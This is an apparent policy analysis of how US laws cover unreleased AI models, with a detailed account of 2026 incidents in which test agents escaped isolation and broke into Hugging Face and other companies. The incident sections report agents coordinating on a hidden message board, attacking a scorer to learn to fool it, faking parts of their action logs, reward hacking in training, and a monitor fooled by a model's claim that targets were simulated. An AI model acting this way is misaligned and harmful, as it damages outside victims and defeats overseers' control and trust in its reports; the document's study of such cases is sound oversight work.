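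SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed an internal model evading its monitors would probably not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The title slightly overstates the problem, because SB 53 preserves other employees' right to report violations under California's general whistleblower law. However, they lack the new act's protection for warning of a danger that breaks no rule.

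### Federal bills and the circular problem

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025, would give the federal government much stronger powers to obtain information than either state has. Developers of advanced AI would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. This duty would apply to anyone developing such systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". Kwon and Casper think that wording could cover a system used only to automate a company's own research.

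The bill has the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, because the department can ask only companies it already knows are covered. A company with a public chatbot is easy to find, but one that trains a powerful model without disclosing it could break the law for years unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

The bill's main sanction would not affect a company that kept its model in-house. It only prohibits developers from deploying a system without complying, and "deploy" means releasing the system or giving access to it outside the developer's custody.

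With a register like New York's, the department would know which companies to ask, and it could then send them all the same question about all training runs above the threshold.

Three newer proposals were before Congress in early December 2026. According to the news site Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they would reach into a company before release:

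- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. That is earlier than a rule that begins at the sale, but a company that never released a model would never need the approval.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so the effect on internal use would depend largely on what its evaluations covered.
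- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would go furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which should cover an escape from a test whether or not the model was ever for sale.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if it passed quickly, the state laws would remain the main American rules on internal use well into 2028.

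### The first year of SB 53

The public can learn little about what companies have filed under SB 53. Starting 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised reports on critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. The law requires no public report on the internal-use summaries, so people outside the state government may never know how many were filed or how detailed they were.

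*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose their reasoning, while public bodies verify their claims. The report calls the law a critical first step. It also concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Verification depends mostly on these two things. The report adds that the state has to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

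California has few ways to check what companies report. The state receives summaries without the underlying test data, and SB 53 provides no independent way to verify them, as Kwon and Casper note. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two newer state laws on auditing. One creates a voluntary scheme of government-approved auditors, and the other creates a register of AI auditors, starting in 2029. Neither requires developers to undergo audits. SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits.

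Outsiders can check a company's public releases against its published commitments. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI may have broken SB 53 by releasing new models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could not have made the same argument about a model that stayed inside the company, because there would have been no release to compare with the commitment.

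The state's largest reported action over a model's behaviour before release relies on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November for public nuisance and for violating California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

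If that is right, the public knew of about a third of the incidents, and the fuller number came out because the state investigated. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. If so, other companies may have had incidents that the state hasn't heard about.

The suit seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The suit also asks for court-ordered changes and the surrender of profits, which could matter far more. Those remedies would go beyond SB 53, whose penalty clause provides only for fines.

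The break-in changed the politics of the law. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Moses lists the plans' subjects as mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. On 18 November the state announced its next steps on mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Moses expects new legislation to be slow, since California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators agree to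 speed them up.

### Objections to wider coverage

Companies have good reason to worry about trade secrets. Details of how a company trains and tests an unreleased model may be worth more to a rival than anything the company has published, and a government office that held such details for every leading developer would be an attractive target for spies. The state laws address these risks by requiring only summaries, limiting who can read them and allowing companies to redact what they publish, but these protections also make the summaries hard to check.

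Kwon and Casper reply that other regulators already handle such secrets. Nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies submit detailed trial protocols before testing begins. Confidential inspection is therefore possible, but a state emergency office may not be able to do it soon, because it would need secure facilities and staff who could understand the results.

Wider coverage could also burden research. A laboratory may produce hundreds of experimental versions of a model and discard most of them within days. If each one needed a formal assessment, researchers would spend much of their time documenting systems that nobody will use, and safety researchers who deliberately train models to misbehave would face the same paperwork. A general exemption for research would solve this but would also exempt automated AI research, which is one of the main reasons to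 regulate internal use. An exemption for versions without access to the internet or the company's important systems would be narrower, though a regulator would still need to confirm the isolation.

Vague triggers are unfair to companies, which can't tell when a duty begins, and make it hard for prosecutors to prove that it did. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's objection that the first RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Yet the amended act, like California's SB 53, uses the word "extensively" without defining it. More exact wording can leave incidents out. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is fairly precise, but it did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face.

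## Incident investigations: harm from models that were never released

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that the company never intended to release and that only a few of its staff used. A commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part.

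The test, called ExploitGym, measures hacking ability. A model must attack a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI ran the models as agents, so each copy worked on its own with a computer and tools. It switched off some of the safeguards in customers' versions to measure the most the models could do. That is a sound reason, but removing safeguards made it much more important to isolate the test environment.

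### Seven weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before anyone outside was harmed. The dates below come mainly from its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed at about this time, but the training continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
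| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline and rebuilt it with fixes |
| 7 July | New ExploitGym runs began | Resumed its security tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an autonomous AI system | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
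| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to the agents | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | The public learned whose models were responsible | Disclosed its role |

The first break-in at Hugging Face came 46 days after the first unauthorised internet access. The team that saw the problem in May did not convey its importance to the leaders who handled the July outage. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

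The June decision is harder to excuse as a failure of communication, because the responders let the run continue even though they knew that agents meant to work separately were exchanging messages and using an internal service to move around the network. In July the company treated the outage as an ordinary security fault. It closed the known hole, and the rebuild happened to erase the agents' improvised message board. Within about a day of the restart, the agents had a new board and a new route to the internet.

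Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. On 19 July, an alert finally alarmed OpenAI, but it was about agents attacking the company's own systems. Staff linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion a day later, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored.

### The damage at both companies

The agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They also copied four private code repositories, some private data and a range of working credentials. They went from a single server to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Dubach's summary of Hugging Face's timeline puts the total at 17,613 recorded actions. Hugging Face's first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets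 that users download.

The agents also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for further attacks. They stored stolen material in a user's account on another service, which OpenAI does not name.

Agents inside OpenAI gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

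### What the training had rewarded

OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model's work is scored. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It used a flaw in the test setup to access the original, copied it and received a high score. In another task, the tools provided could not do what the instructions required, so the agent took control of its own machine to get the result and again scored well.

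This sort of probing and more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. OpenAI had also trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents, which are useful qualities in a research assistant.

ExploitGym then gave the model tasks that may have had no solution. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one, since (0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47. Agents with an impossible task and a very large budget were the most likely to look for a way out.

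None of this proves that the rewards caused the break-in, and OpenAI says only that they may have contributed. If they did, the danger arose during training, weeks before the test that revealed it.

### Who investigated, and what they could not see

OpenAI ran its own investigation, with the security company CrowdStrike among its advisers. OpenAI had the most complete records, but also the most at stake in how they looked. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report leaves out the instructions the company gave the agents.

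OpenAI also invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher spent six days on site. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

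The investigators took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and says this worry affected some of its drafting choices.

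The investigators could not test how the research model would have behaved under other conditions, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. The three of them had far too much material to read, so they delegated most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Some of the records were also unreliable, because agents had faked small parts of the log of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts.

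The most important limit was the scope. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The May warning and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems fell outside that period. The agreement also excluded how well the company's safeguards worked and how well it responded. The public has only OpenAI's account of who knew what and why staff let the tests continue.

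Even so, outside access changed the account of what the agents were doing. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers within hours of setting up the board. They expected the automated scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for cheating, so the effort could not have improved their scores.

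### Rogue models or failed containment

Many headlines said that the models had gone rogue, such as Fatimah's (2026) *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) object in *Sovereign by necessity* that this wording shifts responsibility away from the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. In their view, the models followed instructions to find complex paths through a computer system, and nobody had reliably enforced any limits. They call this a problem of containment and deployment, and argue that regulators focus too much on the terms on which companies release models.

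The dates support the view that people were responsible. People decided to let the June run continue and to restart the tests in July. OpenAI already had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not connected it to these tests.

The claim that the models did as instructed is weaker. According to METR, the instructions made clear that agents should attack only through the specified flaw. Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, or unethical, and joined in anyway. A few refused. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR's transcripts cover only those that found the board, so they don't show how the rest would have behaved. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence,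 called the attack a major warning shot.

Anthropic's experience is a reason to distrust early explanations that blame only the setup. In July it described break-ins by its own models as closer to an operational failure, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew that explanation. Its researchers reran one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through the incident, giving it stronger evidence that the targets were real. The model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

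For rule-making, both explanations lead back to the developer, which chose the training rewards and the containment for the test. The word "rogue" is misleading if it suggests that nobody could have intervened. A rule that covered only containment would not change how models are trained, so the next model would have the same tendencies.

### Other incidents in testing

On 5 August, Meta said that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems during a security test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) traces the incident to a configuration error that left internet access open, whereas OpenAI's agents had broken out through an unknown flaw. The test environment belonged to Irregular, an outside testing company. According to the OECD's incident summary, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026),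 the model also altered the victim's systems.

Meta did not name the victim. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, it promised a full account once it had the facts. Two days after the disclosure, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asking among other things when Meta had detected the activity, when it had told the victim, whether staff had been watching the test in real time and whether the company had notified any federal agency (Blunt Rochester, 2026). Under a working reporting rule, a regulator would already have had this information.

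After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records of past security tests and found three break-ins, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In one, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application. It stopped once it had identified the target as real, but in most of Anthropic's later reruns it continued. In the case with the most serious impact, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In the third, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour.

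The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. In August, the company found a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out about seven months earlier, in January.

Google has since confirmed that its Gemini model hacked three companies in May during a test run by Irregular, according to a report quoted by Willison (2026). Irregular also ran the environments in the Anthropic and Meta cases and in a separate OpenAI incident, as ComplexDiscovery notes. One contractor's mistakes can therefore affect several developers, and a law that covers only developers may miss the company that controls the test. Irregular called for an urgent discussion of standards for internet access during pre-release tests in *Addressing Recent Incidents*.

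These accounts describe stolen credentials, code and data, but no theft of a frontier model's weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions the nearest case, a report that unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. Using a model without permission is less serious than copying it, because the company can cut off access. The lack of reported weight thefts offers little reassurance, since California and New York do not require companies to report a theft that injures nobody.

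### Why the incidents do not give a rate

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of harm is possible. Since July 2026, developers can no longer argue that an unreleased research model poses little danger to outsiders. The investigations also show where warnings failed to reach the right people, which statistics would not reveal.

These investigations cannot show how often models break into real systems. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had done so, or about one in 23,500. Its wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, many from work unrelated to security, and raised the total to seven, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, although the models were no safer. Neither rate measures how often a model breaks into something when it has both a hacking task and an open connection, which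 would be the useful figure.

The number of known incidents also depends on who looks for them. Anthropic searched only because OpenAI had disclosed its own case, and Anthropic's first search missed an incident. California's complaint alleges many more losses of control at OpenAI than the company had made public. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That list includes both serious break-ins and minor cheating, and companies that keep poor records will tend to look safer on it. METR wants developers to track incidents systematically. It also wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents and to be able to run the models involved.

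### Which duty would have led to earlier action

A duty to get approval before release would have made no difference, because OpenAI never planned to release the main model. Whether or not Article 55 of the EU AI Act applied, a duty to report serious harm would have taken effect too late, because OpenAI did not know about the harm until 20 July. It told Hugging Face the same day.

A duty to report any escape from isolation, whether or not it caused harm, could have applied from late May. Under New York's 72-hour limit, a report would have been due about six weeks before the break-in. The duty would have helped only if the team that noticed the internet access had recognised it as reportable and the authority had acted on the report. It is doubtful that the team would have recognised this in May, but much more likely by 27 June, because responders had traced the activity to the test by then.

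OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, early enough to stop the tests. This makes continuous monitoring look more helpful than it would have been, because OpenAI had improved the system after studying this incident. Monitors can also be fooled. When Anthropic tried a new type of monitor on its own cases, it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated.

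The duty most likely to have prevented the break-in is to stop the test when agents get past its limits, and not to restart until a senior person has established how they did it and why they tried. It would have applied on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and again on 5 July. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that OpenAI launched on or after 7 July, so applying the duty on 5 July would still have been early enough. Establishing why the agents tried matters because OpenAI did stop in July, but it fixed the fault it had found and restarted within two days.

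OpenAI has since adopted part of this rule voluntarily. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. False alarms will interrupt legitimate research, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to classify alerts as less severe. An inspector could check for that by comparing the time of each alert with the time the test stopped, if the company had to keep both records.

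In the Meta and Anthropic cases, the internet connection was already open, so the models did not have to defeat the isolation. A basic duty to check every connection before each test would probably have prevented those break-ins, but it would not have caught the unknown flaws that OpenAI's agents found.

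## Company figures and outside reviews: how models are used before release

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested. Companies also give unreleased models everyday work, such as writing code and running experiments. Outsiders can now estimate how far Anthropic's internal models are ahead of the ones it sells. The main source is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data.

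### The gap between internal and public models

METR's assessment includes a chart that plots each internal model at the date when most Anthropic employees could use it. The chart shows the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number.

The index uses item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each model's capability and each test's difficulty together. A plain average would make a model that took only easy tests look better than one that took hard ones. In the method's usual form, a model of capability *C* taking a test of difficulty *D* has an expected score of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))), where *a* measures how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. If *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%, so a score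 of 50% on a hard test counts for more than the same score on an easy one.

Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. Most of the models come from Epoch's public data, but most of the benchmarks are internal to Anthropic. Few results link the two sets, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* (November 2026) uses METR's chart to compare Anthropic's internal and public models day by day from late February to late September. The internal models led by about 5 points on average. Allowing for the period when Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 raises the average to 5.4, and another assumption lowers it to 4.5.

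Points on the index have no natural meaning, but they can be converted into time. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum comment that reworks METR's chart, uses a trend of 29 points a year. At that pace, a gain of 5 points takes about two months (5 ÷ 29 = 0.17 years). In METR's main analysis, scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, which implies an earlier pace of about 15 points a year. At that earlier pace, Anthropic would have needed about four months to build the same lead.

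Two months is a rough average and covers only Anthropic. dprkay notes that two of the internal models share dates with public ones and differ from them by less than two points, or about three weeks of progress. The true lead may also be longer than the chart suggests, since a small team can work with a model before most employees get it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months, but progress was slower then. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its public index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before.

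Internal models also affect estimates of how fast AI is advancing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos Preview appeared, with no lasting change of pace. The internal models make that hard to believe. dprkay found that a jump followed by a smaller acceleration, to about 1.6 times the old pace, also fits the data well, so the choice between the two patterns remains open.

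The gap may widen. Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that companies should release a model before using it to build its successor, but notes that release takes a lot of work. A company has to build safeguards and interfaces, deal with cloud partners and lawyers, and train the model for jobs its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. If the leading company expects to gain more from faster research than from sales, it has less reason to do that work. This is a prediction from incentives, and a company that needs revenue to pay for computing power has more reason to release.

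### AI's share of development work

The most direct evidence on how useful an unreleased model is comes from Anthropic, which polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, before any partner programme for Mythos Preview existed. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model as without any AI, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October, employees put the speed-up from the best internal model at about 12 times on average. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

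Anthropic's figures on code come from its own records. By May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. Executives had quoted more than 90% because they also counted scripts and experimental code, according to The Decoder. In an October securities filing, Anthropic said Claude's share of September code contributions was above 90%, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026).

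The amount of code has grown even faster. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In the filing, the figure for the third quarter is more than 45 times. That is a more than fivefold jump in three months, probably because code was counted differently or because agents have started producing far more of it. Anthropic had already called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

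A figure for research matters more than one for coding, which is only part of the work. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to rate the work. It also used Claude to judge whether coding sessions had succeeded, and found a 76% success rate on the most open-ended tasks in May. A model that rates the work of related models may miss the same errors they do.

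Anthropic has reasons to want high numbers. It has filed to sell shares to the public, and its chief executive argues that AI's growing role in research is a reason to slow the industry down. It also has a reason to want a low number for overall acceleration, because its safety policy had set a warning threshold at a doubling of the pace. False statements in a securities filing carry legal risk, which makes the figure for the share of code somewhat more credible, but that figure doesn't measure research progress.

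OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks given to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

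Staff chose which tasks to give the agents, which can bias the success rate in either direction. The rate overstates how well agents would do on other tasks if researchers give them only promising ones, and it understates the agents' improvement if researchers give them harder tasks as they come to trust them. OpenAI sells AI agents, so it benefits from reporting a rising trend, but a company that only wanted to impress customers would be unlikely to publish a failure rate above 50%.

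*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The measure is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes 80% of the time. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam is arguing against predictions of imminent superintelligence and relies on the companies' own data, but a difference this large is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of useful work inside a company.

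Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

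Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI's contribution may have grown since October, or he may have meant help that is valuable but doesn't change the overall trend. The October finding has more data behind it, but Google designed the index and chose what to count, and a finding of no speed-up weakens the case for special controls on its research. Kavukcuoglu, for his part, was discussing new models and had an incentive to make the company sound ahead of its competitors.

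### Limits of the companies' figures

The companies measure different things, so their figures can't be used to rank them. Anthropic reports a share of merged code, OpenAI a rate of completed tasks and Google a capability trend, and all three companies could have the same degree of automation.

The share of work that AI does is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If Claude's 26% of Anthropic's research work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the old time, and research would go 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate is about twice the old pace. The two figures are compatible if AI also speeds up the work that people lead, but the 26% figure doesn't measure that effect.

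For a regulator, the biggest omission is that most of these numbers don't separate released models from unreleased ones. Claude may have written 90% of the code, but it is unclear from that figure how much came from a version customers could also use. The March poll is an exception because it covered one named model before its release.

Productivity figures don't measure safety either. A company could publish every figure above without revealing whether anyone monitored the agents. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that companies have often not deployed safeguards for internal use, according to Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who wrote a paper on automated AI research with staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Even honest disclosure has limits, because there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. *Evidence about risk should be transparent*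 (Cotra, 2026) adds that companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute.

### What outside reviewers have been able to check

METR has done most of the outside checking. In October 2025 it reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a wider pilot in early 2026, which led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

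In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the claim but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. A staff survey had too few respondents, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because its own tests supported the claim and there was no public sign that the model had automated a key field.

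On 20 October, METR published its review of a different part of Anthropic's August risk report, on the danger that misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, could cause catastrophic harm. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it made no redactions.

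METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because the company's safeguards or training would prevent one. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

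A judgement that depends on models having limited capability becomes outdated as they improve. This judgement concerned models from mid-July and appeared 97 days later. By late September, Anthropic's staff were already using a newer internal model, labelled Model 4 in METR's chart.

METR had much better access for its November assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models' test scores, and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI for the work. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and Brinsa adds that it had not asked to.

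Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The growth in index scores gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

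METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration but called this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI. If the pace doubled and the contributions simply add up, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI.

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company says it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how to accelerate research could make the problem worse. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR, and *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to the company, too small and without any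 authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. Its criticism of the risk reports suggests that those ties haven't silenced it, but that criticism doesn't answer the objection about authority. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, as *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes.

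Public and private evidence can be compared in one case. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and added that it might plausibly have passed that level. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was defensible, but it hid how close Anthropic was to a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

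### Mythos Preview under three reporting schedules

Mythos Preview shows how much the timing of a report matters. Anthropic's staff began using it on 24 February 2026, and selected partners got access 42 days later, on 7 April. Only its successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were released generally, on 9 June, 105 days after staff began using Mythos Preview.

Suppose a regulator received quarterly summaries at the end of March, June, September and December, and an annual review at the end of the year. The first reports to cover the model would have arrived as follows:

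| Report | Date | Days after internal use began | What the regulator would have learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly summary | 31 March | 35 | The company's summary of its risk assessment, a week before partners got access |
| Release-time report, if partner access counts as release | 7 April | 42 | Detailed test results and incidents from six weeks of internal use |
| Release-time report, if only general release counts | 9 June | 105 | Detailed results for the successors, and perhaps nothing separate on Mythos Preview |
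| Annual review | 31 December | 310 | A description of a model that newer ones had long replaced |

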